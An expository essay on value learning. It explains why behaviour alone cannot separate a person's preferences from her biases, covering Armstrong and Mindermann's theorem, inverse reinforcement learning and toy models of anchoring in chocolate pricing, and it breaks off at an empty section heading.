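# Learning human values and biases from a few labelled examples and human-written text

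## Values, biases and the evidence for them

Value learning is an area of artificial intelligence research that tries to have machines infer what people want from evidence, so that nobody has to write it down as rules. Most of this evidence is what people do and say. But people make mistakes in pursuing what they want, and a machine that treats those mistakes as preferences will help people repeat them.

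Retirement saving illustrates the difficulty. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a survey at one company in which two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. An employee who means to save but keeps spending may simply care more about the present than about her old age, in which case spending serves her well and her stated plan doesn't reflect what she values. Or she may have a false belief, such as that savings grow slowly, which gives her less reason to save. Many people neglect compound interest, and *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) reports that households more prone to this error save less and borrow more.

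Alternatively, she may want to save, know what saving would bring, and still fail to do it when the time comes. Suppose, following Beshears and colleagues, that saving takes away 4 units of enjoyment and gives back 6 one period later, and that she gives anything that isn't immediate half its full weight. A month ahead, she halves both the loss and the gain (−2 + 3 = 1), so saving looks worthwhile. On the day itself, the loss counts in full (−4 + 3 = −1), so she puts off saving, and she does so again the next month for the same reason. Economists call this present bias.

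Goda, Levy and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, measured all three tendencies in a broad sample of Americans, whose retirement savings averaged $132,926. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with about $20,400 less in savings for lower long-run patience, $12,700 less for greater present bias, and $13,400 less for greater neglect of compounding. These are associations across a population, so they don't show which reading fits a particular employee. The names don't show this either, because Goda and colleagues call the last two biases but add that present bias "may be considered a preference parameter", while the neglect of compounding is an error of perception. For some people, none of the three readings is right. Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the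 U.S. and Singapore*, found that about half of respondents aged 60 to 74 regretted not having saved more, and that this regret was associated mainly with economic shocks and hardly at all with signs of procrastination.

A preference is what a person wants, as distinct from what she does, and her values are all her preferences, including moral ones. A belief is what she takes to be true about the world. A bias is a systematic way in which her choices depart from what would best serve her preferences given her beliefs. By these definitions, the neglect of compound interest is a false belief, even if it is called a bias, and present bias is a bias only if she really wants to save.

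Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, express these ideas mathematically. A policy, written π, maps every situation a person could meet to what she would do in it, such as on a payday with the rent due or on a payday with the rent paid. A reward function, written R, represents her preferences by giving each situation and action a number, in their version between −1 and 1. A planner, written p, is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes her good judgment, her lapses and her false beliefs, because R represents only her preferences. Someone who watches her can learn at most π.

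### What people say and what they choose

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are the wants that would explain their choices. Economists have mostly trusted revealed preferences, reasoning that choices have consequences for the person making them, while saying something usually has few.

People's choices are misleading evidence of what they want when something else determines those choices. Beshears and colleagues cite four companies that changed whether new employees joined the savings plan by default. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the firm. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The difference in paperwork is unlikely to have changed how much these employees wanted a pension. Similarly, new credit card holders pay about four times as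 much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. If we treated the early fees as revealed preferences, we would conclude that new cardholders preferred paying a $30 late fee to paying the bill on time.

What people say they value can also mislead because they don't have to pay for it. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a statistical review of 87 studies that asked people to put a price on a good, finds that respondents overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. But what people say is sometimes better evidence than what they do. Beshears and colleagues quote figures showing that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year and then started again. Their daily smoking is therefore an incomplete guide to what they want.

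Beshears and colleagues conclude that self-reports deserve some weight but should not be taken at face value. This leaves open when to trust what people say over what they do. In one method they discuss, the economist first fits a model of behaviour, including people's errors, to the data, and then explicitly adds a set of "normative axioms" that determine which of the fitted quantities count as the person's real preferences. The economist has to supply these axioms because they cannot be derived from the data.

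### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, programmers give a system a reward function, and by trial and error the system finds a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way: the system starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that the behaviour would serve. For this it needs an assumption about how wants lead to acts. Perfect choice is too strict, since a single slip would refute it. The usual assumption is therefore noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options with higher probability:

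P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, U(c) is the total reward she can expect from it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. If saving is worth 2 to her and spending is worth 1, she saves 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

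Inference runs this formula in reverse, from the frequencies to the rewards. If the employee's errors are random, they average out over a long enough record. But no value of β makes the worse option more likely than the better one. If she spends on eight paydays out of ten, the formula therefore implies that she prefers spending, and a longer record with the same pattern strengthens that conclusion. The method can't distinguish a lapse that recurs every month from a preference. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) considers agents with two competing decision systems and shows that inference which assumes a rational actor can get their goals wrong and lead to "help" that leaves them worse off.

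Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied the problem using a small map of restaurants. A character sets off by the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. The researchers asked 31 people to explain this. Some thought he did not know of a nearer donut store, some that he liked this one better, and some that he gave in to temptation. These are the same three explanations as for the employee who does not save. In another experiment, participants saw the same path, but they knew that the character had accurate information and had already seen him make two trips that suggested he liked the cafe. They rated temptation as the best explanation.

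Evans and colleagues then built a model that allows for false beliefs and for overvaluing immediate rewards. From a record of two visits to the donut store and one to the cafe, a model that assumes only noisy rationality would infer that the person prefers donuts and treat the cafe visit as noise. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The human figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split and supports the model only weakly. The model also reached its answer only because the researchers had built the right kind of error into it by hand.

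Other papers add further kinds of bias. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose memory is imperfect, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people who are still finding out what is rewarding. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that such a list depends on what psychologists know so far, and that a missing bias leads to wrong inferences. Leaving the list open and inferring the biases from data does not work either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function. Inference also needs what they call a normative assumption, which is a statement about what counts as a preference, a belief or a bias that nobody can deduce from observation.

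### Pretraining, fine-tuning and learning from a few examples

Human writing, which language models learn from, is one place to look for such assumptions. A language model is an AI system that predicts text. In its first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs through a very large body of unlabelled writing and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually come next more probable. A model can better predict how a story about a man who swears off cigarettes on New Year's Eve continues if it has learned regularities about what people want and how they fail, so pretraining favours learning them. The model can also pick up the failings themselves. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models acquire human cognitive biases in pretraining and in the training that follows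 it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one widely used form, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Horter and colleagues note that the reward model is usually based on noisy rationality, with one fixed β for all comparisons. If most people who judge a question fall for the same fallacy, the fallacious answer therefore earns the higher reward. To counter this, they use another language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a bias, and lower β for that judgement accordingly. In one of their two tests, they used only 20 labelled examples per bias to correct estimates that pointed the wrong way. The fine-tuned models chose biased answers less often, although the researchers had simulated the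 biased judgements rather than collected them from people. Because β never falls below zero in their method, a suspect judgement can lose its influence but can't count as evidence for the opposite preference.

Few-shot learning means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples by relying on earlier learning. A child who knows many animals needs only one picture of a tapir to recognise the next. Programmers can fine-tune a language model briefly on the examples, or they can put the examples in its prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Either way, the examples mostly select among distinctions the model learned in pretraining, so five cases labelled "bias" or "preference" might be enough where a system without that background would need thousands. If several distinctions fit the five cases equally well, the model may use one that nobody intended.

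### Whether values are preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating values as preferences. A preference, they argue, only ranks two options, and people construct such rankings from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. An AI that knows only the rankings will not know how to extend them to new cases in ways that people would endorse. Some choices may have no ranking at all. Someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedoms may find neither option better, but not find them equal either. Assigning a single number to each option cannot represent this. The objection applies to inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a reward function represents a person's values well enough. It also applies to labelling cases as preference, belief or bias, at least insofar as this presupposes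 that there is a preference to label. Learning from text is less exposed to the objection, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may pick up a rough sense of evaluative concepts from human writing, though they consider these systems poor models of people on their own.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, among others, have proposed combining the two sources. People would label a few cases, and the AI would learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and other human writing. How well can an AI use labels and text to tell the employee's wish from her lapse? Where do they mislead it? And what could it do to her once it knows her weaknesses?

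## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The case for labels rests on a result that Armstrong and Mindermann published in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. An earlier version appears in Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine inferring a person's preferences has a complete model of her surroundings, so it knows which situations can arise, which actions she can take in them, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. It also knows her whole policy π, even for situations that never come up. Watching her for longer or asking her questions would add nothing, because π already includes everything she would do, including how she would answer if someone asked whether she wanted to save.

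The machine's task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A planner maps every possible reward function to a policy, so it also determines what she would do if she wanted something else. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

### Every reward function fits every policy

The central theorem is short. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

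For any π and any R, let p be the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Likewise, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore cannot refute an economist's assumption that people always choose what is best for them, as long as the reward function can vary freely from one situation to the next.

For example, an employee might face only two situations, a payday with the rent still due and a payday with the rent paid, and in each she can either save or spend. She saves when the rent is due and spends when it is paid. Perhaps she always prefers to save, so that saving is worth 1 to her and spending 0, but is careful only when the rent is due. Then her planner picks the better option when the rent is due and the worse option when it is paid. Or perhaps she always prefers to spend, so that saving is worth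 −1 and spending 0, but saves when the rent is due out of fear. Then her planner picks the worse option when the rent is due and the better one when it is paid.

Both accounts predict the same behaviour in both situations, but they imply opposite kinds of help. If the first is right, a banking app should move her money into savings before she can spend it. If the second is right, the app should reassure her that she can afford to spend.

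Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning leaves some ambiguity about a person's rewards. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which option is best, so this ambiguity is harmless. Different sets of wants may also lead to the same actions in one environment, but if the person chooses optimally, observing her in enough other environments can settle which set she has. The ambiguity from imperfect choice is worse because no number of environments removes it.

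It also remains if the machine reasons with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the machine has to average over the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p, and P(p) is the probability the machine assigns to each planner before it receives any data on behaviour. Without P(p), the left-hand side cannot be calculated. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

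### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

The theorem allows absurd explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann single out three, which they call degenerate. Two of them use a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in a situation and 0 to everything else. For the employee, they look like this:

| Planner and reward function | Rent due: save / spend | Rent paid: save / spend | How the planner chooses | What she does |
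|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows π and ignores rewards | Saves, then spends |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Saves, then spends |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Saves, then spends |

The same check works for any policy. The indifferent planner p_π returns π for every reward function, so p_π(0) = π. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under R_π that action is always π(s), the one she takes in situation s, so p_g(R_π) = π. For the last pair, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

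An AI that adopted the zero reward would conclude that nothing matters to the employee and would have no reason to help her with anything. If it adopted R_π, it would conclude that she never makes a mistake and help her go on exactly as before. If it adopted −R_π, it would conclude that everything she does is a mistake and try to stop her each time.

### How much a wrong reward function can cost

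An AI that can't tell what someone wants can do little to limit the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Tom Everitt and colleagues' theorem about corrupted reward signals.

Let σ be the AI's own policy, and let V(σ, R) be the total reward that the person can expect from it if her reward function is R. The regret of σ is the difference between the best achievable total and this one:

Reg(σ, R) = max V(·, R) − V(σ, R)

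The theorem states that for every σ there is a reward function under which the regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Let R be the reward function under which the largest possible regret occurs. The total that σ earns under −R is the negative of its total under R, so these totals cancel when we add its regrets under the two reward functions. The sum is therefore the gap between the best and worst totals achievable under R, which equals the largest possible regret. So at least one of the two regrets must be at least half the largest possible regret.

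Suppose the AI chooses for the employee on a single payday. Either saving is worth 1 to her and spending −1, or the reverse, so a wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the AI tosses a fair coin, her expected value is 0 instead of the 1 she would get from the right choice, so the regret is 1 in both cases. Any other rule has a higher regret in one of them.

The bound describes a worst case in which every reward function remains possible. An AI that considered some reward functions much more likely than others could expect to do better, but by the theorem, it would need a reason other than her behaviour to favour them.

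### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many impossibility results of this kind no longer hold if we assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through three dots on a line, but we reasonably expect a fourth dot to be on the line too. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that Occam's razor doesn't make it possible to infer preferences from behaviour alone.

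The proof measures simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. K(π) is this length for the policy, and K(p, R) is the length for a planner and reward function together.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy, because it only has to apply p to R. This takes a short extra instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. In the other direction, a program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce a degenerate pair, such as "return this policy and ignore the reward" or "give 1 to what this policy does, then take the maximum". Putting the two steps together gives

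K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is the length of the extra instructions. If the shortest program for the employee's policy were a million bits long and the extra instructions took a few hundred, each degenerate pair would be within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible explanation.

The sign of the reward function is also a problem. If (p, R) is compatible with the employee's behaviour, so is (−p, −R). Negating both parts of either pair gives the other, so neither pair's description can be much longer than the other's. The two accounts of the employee are related in this way, since one planner errs wherever the other chooses well and one reward function is the negative of the other. Description length therefore gives no good grounds for deciding whether she wants to save or to avoid saving.

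This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right planner and reward function while every other pair takes an enormous program, and in that language the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the extra instructions are short. They leave the meaning of "short" to intuition because there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. This leaves a gap in the formal argument, but a narrow one, because ordinary programming languages can find a maximum or change a sign in about a line, and designing the exceptional language would require already knowing what the person wants.

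Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner still scores well because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The two greedy pairs also score well, provided that a planner may read the reward function's program code. If only the reward function has to be simple, the zero reward scores best, and if only the planner has to be simple, the greedy planner does. A rule that both must be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest, which is hardly better.

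### Whether the right explanation is longer

The results so far prove that bad explanations are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is considerably longer. They argue for this informally.

They first argue that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of detail about bias. It would have to determine how much the employee loses through her lapses in every situation she could meet, and how her losses differ from a colleague's. The degenerate pairs determine her losses trivially. Under two of them she never loses anything, and under the anti-greedy one she loses exactly 1 at every step.

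Much of this detail also seems to come from whoever is judging rather than from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and haven't found one.

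These arguments make it plausible that the reasonable pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest description of the behaviour, which is harder to establish. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that predicts it might first compute what the person wants and then how she goes wrong. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so in that case they would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, and a search for the shortest explanation might find the right one. The failure to find a simple rule so far is some evidence against this possibility, but it is not conclusive.

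Even if the conjecture is false, the right explanation would be only one of several near the minimum complexity, at most a few instructions shorter than the degenerate pairs. Its negative would be equally close to the minimum, since "take the maximum" is no shorter than "take the minimum".

### The same argument in terms of information

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the result without programs or programming languages:

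H(R, p) > H(π)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about something. The inequality means that learning a person's full policy could not remove all our uncertainty about her reward function and planner.

We can check the inequality with the employee example. Suppose the two reward functions and two planners in the example are the only ones possible, and all four combinations are equally likely. Then H(R, p) is 2 bits. Two of the combinations make the employee save when the rent is due and spend when it is paid, and the other two make her do the opposite. This gives two equally likely policies, so H(π) is 1 bit. Observing all of her behaviour therefore provides only one of the two bits and leaves unknown whether she wants to save.

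In general, because the pair determines the policy, the following holds for any finite set of candidates:

H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π)

The last term is the uncertainty about the pair that remains once the policy is known. The inequality is strict exactly when this term is above zero, that is, when at least two pairs with non-zero probability produce the same policy. The theorem guarantees that different pairs produce the same policy, but not that an observer gives more than one of them non-zero probability. If we were certain from the start that the employee's lapses come when the rent is paid, only two combinations would remain. Both sides would then equal 1 bit, and her behaviour would reveal what she wants, because our certainty about her lapses would already have supplied the missing bit.

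Gorman and Armstrong also assume that anyone who knows p and π can deduce R. This is false in the formal model, because the indifferent planner produces the same policy whatever the person wants. They acknowledge this in a footnote and set aside only preferences that would not affect action in any conceivable circumstance.

A reader of the blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* doubted its premise, saying that human behaviour contains a huge amount of information, most of it unrelated to what people want, so a description in terms of beliefs and preferences is a simplification. The reply was that we can also explain all behaviour by saying that people are fully rational and always do what they want, and that this is simpler than any explanation that includes biases. This is correct for complete explanations, but preferences and biases could still provide the best rough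 summary of behaviour, and a machine with limited memory would need a rough summary.

### Looking inside, and dividing the description into parts

If behaviour isn't enough, the machine could examine how the person makes her decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only if Bob had four tens, which is improbable. But Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reward functions under these two explanations are exact negatives of each other.

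Reading Alice's algorithm would show us whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that. *Learning human preferences*, a blog post about different levels of access to a system, distinguishes knowing how a system works internally from knowing what its parts mean. Neurons aren't labelled, so someone has to decide which brain activity counts as a preference, which is the same kind of decision that observing behaviour left unsettled.

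A commenter on that post made what is probably the best objection to the simplicity argument. Programs get shorter when programmers divide them into reusable parts, and goals are a very useful part to separate out. When hockey teams switch sides for the second period, a description that separates each team's aim from the way it plays needs only a small change, while a description without aims has to account for all the new movements from scratch. If people find it useful to think in terms of goals, then goals should also be useful to an AI looking for short descriptions.

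Armstrong replied that the division giving the shortest description is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else. Separating them seems easy to us because we have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute wants, beliefs and errors to other people. The same division may not be simple for an agent without one. He conceded that it might be simple even then, and thought that experiments should decide.

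The objection is stronger against a system trained on human writing, which may have learned parts of our theory of mind, than against the idealised search for short programs in the proof. But it shows at most that an AI would separate aims from methods, not that it would tell the true aims from their opposites. Two hockey teams that both wanted to lose, and always chose the worst way to do so, would play the same game as two teams trying to win, and we could separate its description into aims and methods just as neatly.

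*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains why a theory that predicts behaviour well may not be enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what they will do. An AI meant to serve people also needs to find out what would satisfy them, and explanations that predict their behaviour equally well can give opposite answers.

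Some economists would reject the search for a true pair (p, R). *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen without their errors, because such attempts rely on a model of a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If no such agent exists, there may be no true pair to find. The proof holds either way, because it concerns which pairs fit the behaviour. But if there is no true pair, an assumption that selects one would partly determine what the person's preferences are, and it would be harder to say what it means for the assumption to be wrong.

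### Normative assumptions

According to the blog post *Normative assumptions*, a machine needs normative assumptions that can distinguish between pairs with the same policy. One example is the assumption that people's statements of regret are accurate. If the employee says the day after payday that she wishes she had saved, this assumption favours the explanation that she wants to save but lapses. Without it, her statement is just more behaviour, which she might have produced to please whoever asked.

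The result is compatible with the fact that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong (2020), in a post also titled *Learning human preferences*, writes that he has repeatedly had trouble explaining this, and that the result is neither irrelevant nor a claim that we can't really know anything. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people who agree about someone's preferences must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The theorem doesn't show that a machine needs many such assumptions, or that they are hard to state. In the two-by-two example, a single bit was enough. Even a method that learns a person's biases from tasks with known goals needs an assumption of this kind, because somebody has to say what the goals were.

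For real people, the list of assumptions could be long. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern conflicts among a person's own preferences, such as whether moral values outweigh tastes, or how her preferences apply to situations nobody has met before. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write out by hand. Their alternative is to use labelled examples, which are themselves normative assumptions, because no machine can learn values from unlabelled data alone. Programmers may already be supplying such assumptions without noticing whenever they correct an "obvious" error in a system's output.

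## A price experiment with chocolates: telling a bias from a taste

Armstrong's favourite example of a label that hardly anyone disputes is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In the experiment he has in mind, people look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and then name the price they would pay. Those with higher digits name higher prices. How people classify the effect matters more here than whether it replicates. Almost everyone calls it a bias, and nobody argues that people value naming prices close to numbers they have just seen.

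*Three anchorings* compares this with two other cases in which a single detail changes the price. People will pay a very rude chocolate vendor less than an ordinarily polite one, and they will pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones. Armstrong expects almost everyone to agree that paying more for better taste reflects a preference, but he expects people to disagree about the rude vendor. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolates, but there are arguments for taking it into account in social situations.

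Armstrong didn't run the experiments with the vendors or the tastes, and his verdicts on them are also predictions. His verdict about the vendor is the least certain, because rudeness could affect the price in several ways. A buyer may dislike giving money to rude people, which is a preference. She may also believe, as a reader of the post suggested, that a rude vendor who is still in business must have great chocolate, and this would push the price up. Or the encounter may put her in a bad mood that makes the chocolates less appealing. An AI that sees only prices can't tell these explanations apart, and Armstrong thinks that inverse reinforcement learning of human preferences can start only once AIs can make such distinctions.

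### A buyer with two parts

In 2019, Armstrong modelled the cases of the number and the taste in a simple way. A simplified person, H, watches a film clip and then says how much she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one clip, a character wondering what to pay for the same bar spins a wheel that gives either £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character eats the bar, and H sees whether it contains nuts. H offers £1 after seeing £0.01 or a bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing £100 or a bar with nuts.

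Her prices follow the same pattern in both cases, so Armstrong looks inside her. H consists of a modeller, M, which works out what the decision depends on, and an assessor, A, which puts a price on things. She decides in four steps:

1. The clip m and the question q ("how much is a bar of chocolate worth?") go to both M and A.
2. M sends A a message, v₂, containing the variables it considers important.
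3. A sends back a price, v₃.
4. M gives that price as H's answer.

After the clip with the wheel, M passes on only the question, so v₂ = q. But A has also received the clip, and it answers £1 or £3 depending on where the wheel stopped. After the clip with the nuts, M sends v₂ = {q, n}, where n is 1 if the bar contains nuts and 0 if it doesn't. A answers £3 if n = 1 and £1 if n = 0.

Classifying the wheel's influence as a bias requires a normative assumption as well as knowledge of this mechanism. Armstrong's assumption, α, is that key variables M does not pass on are not relevant to H's reward function. The wheel affects her price without going through M, so under α its influence doesn't reflect what she wants. The nuts do go through M, but α only rules variables out, so it can't prove that she likes nuts. Armstrong concludes only that the difference the nuts make is likely a preference.

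He then describes a second agent, H′, who names the same prices but whose modeller passes on different variables.

| Agent and clip | What M passes to A | Prices | Verdict under α |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, wheel | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |
| H, nuts | The question and whether there are nuts | £1 or £3 | Likely a preference |
| H′, wheel | The question and whether the wheel gave £0.01 or £100 | £1 or £3 | Likely a preference |
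| H′, nuts | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |

Armstrong accepts that H′ would care where the wheel stopped and that the nuts would bias it, but he wouldn't call such an agent human. In *Three anchorings*, he acknowledges that using an agent's inner workings to tell a bias from a taste conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the philosophical view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays.

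Psychology offers some support for dividing the buyer in this way. *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (2023) describes a mind in which a pre-conscious system stores how informative a cue usually is, and conscious thought has access only to that system's output. On this account, a typical bias occurs when a normally informative cue affects our judgement even though we know it is irrelevant in that case. The prices other people pay are usually evidence of what a thing is worth, so a price produced by a wheel could bias the buyer by the same process.

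As with Alice's poker algorithm, though, this works only if we already know what the parts mean, and nobody has a labelled diagram of a real buyer. In a discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong responded to a similar doubt by saying that we can identify how people model their own situation and which outcomes they judge better or worse. He added that neuroscience already offers some insight into this. This is a hope about future research, and α would need a fairly detailed map.

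Even with the map, α would sometimes give the wrong verdict. Someone may enjoy chocolate more from a heavy box without ever noticing that the box makes a difference, and α would classify this pleasure as a bias. A buyer might also reason deliberately that she must buy something because she has already spent an hour in the queue. Her modeller passes the hour on, so α would not classify its influence as a bias. In the case of the rude vendor, α's verdict depends on whether the buyer's modeller passes the rudeness on, but people could agree that she noticed the rudeness and still disagree about whether it should count.

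Classifying the wheel's influence as a bias also doesn't tell us what H would have paid without it, which could be £1, £3 or something in between. The size of the effect varies, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If people construct their preferences when someone asks, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe, there may be no original price to recover. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) models people who are unsure what things are worth to them. Such a person may not be able to name a price for a box of chocolates, but she can still tell that it is worth less to her than $80, which gives her some information about her own valuation. The model produces what economists call coherent arbitrariness, in which an arbitrary number shifts people's prices but the differences between those prices remain sensible.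 If this is how anchoring works, the number influences her partly because she is making reasonable use of the little she knows.

### Six buyers who bid alike

Looking inside a buyer is hard, but a cleverer experiment on her behaviour would not be enough to replace it, as Armstrong (2021) explains in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. A buyer bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to you. One kind, milk or dark, is worth €40 to her and the other €30. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0 at random, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. Suppose she bids €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0, while for dark she bids €40 after hearing 60 and €20 after hearing 0.

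The obvious explanation is that she prefers milk chocolate and that anchoring moves her bids by €10. But she might instead get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price closer to the number she has just heard. She might also prefer dark chocolate. If the word "sweet" raises her bids by €10 and "sour" lowers them by €10, she would bid 30 + 10 = €40 for milk and 40 − 10 = €30 for dark before the number has its effect, just like someone who prefers milk. The words could be a bias, or she could really enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet, rather as a placebo can still work to some extent on people who know about it. With two explanations for the number and three for the difference between milk and dark, there are six possible buyers:

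| Planner and reward function | Prefers | Why the number moves her bid | Why the word moves her bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hₐ, R_m | Milk | Bias | It doesn't |
| Hᵣ, Rₐ + R_m | Milk | Satisfaction | It doesn't |
| H_ca, R_d | Dark | Bias | Bias |
| H_c, Rₐ + R_d | Dark | Satisfaction | Bias |
| Hₐ, R_c + R_d | Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Hᵣ, R_c + Rₐ + R_d | Dark | Satisfaction | Enjoyment |

The letters under H stand for her biases: a for anchoring, c for the connotations of words, and r for rational, meaning she has neither bias. The letters under R stand for what she values: milk chocolate, dark chocolate, naming nearby numbers (a) or pleasant descriptions (c).

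If the six are equally likely, her bids leave log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information missing. Anyone buying her a present would need most of that information. If the words have no effect on her, milk is the right choice. If they are a bias, she would be happier with dark chocolate, although she bids less for it. If she enjoys the description itself, milk called "sweet" is worth €40 to her and dark called "sour" is worth €30, but dark called "sweet" would be worth €50.

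Repeating the auction would only produce the same four bids, but we could let the buyer choose which number the announcer mentions. A buyer who enjoys naming nearby numbers might ask for 0, so that she can enjoy doing so while bidding low. A buyer who knows she is prone to anchoring would ask for the price she already had in mind, so that the number can't distort her bid, and one who is prone to it but doesn't know might pick a number at random.

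If she asks for 40 before bidding on milk, this looks like good evidence of a bias. But we can save the rational explanation by adding another reward, R′, for choosing numbers close to one's own valuation when asked to. The pair (Hᵣ, Rₐ + R′ + R_m) then fits the new data too. Armstrong argues that this seems contrived to us because we assume that people want more money, are fairly good at getting it, and either know how to correct for anchoring or consider the number irrelevant. A test that replaces "sour" with "savoury" also relies on our knowing which word sounds nicer. Without such knowledge, our sense of what is simple can mislead us. For example, Thor may seem a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, even though a program describing him would be much longer.

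*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* goes further and claims that full rationality will always explain the behaviour better than a mixture of preferences and biases. This claim rests on a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann left unproved. The six buyers are a problem even without the conjecture, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem some pair will fit any result of a new experiment.

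### Why people's judgements of one another can serve as labels

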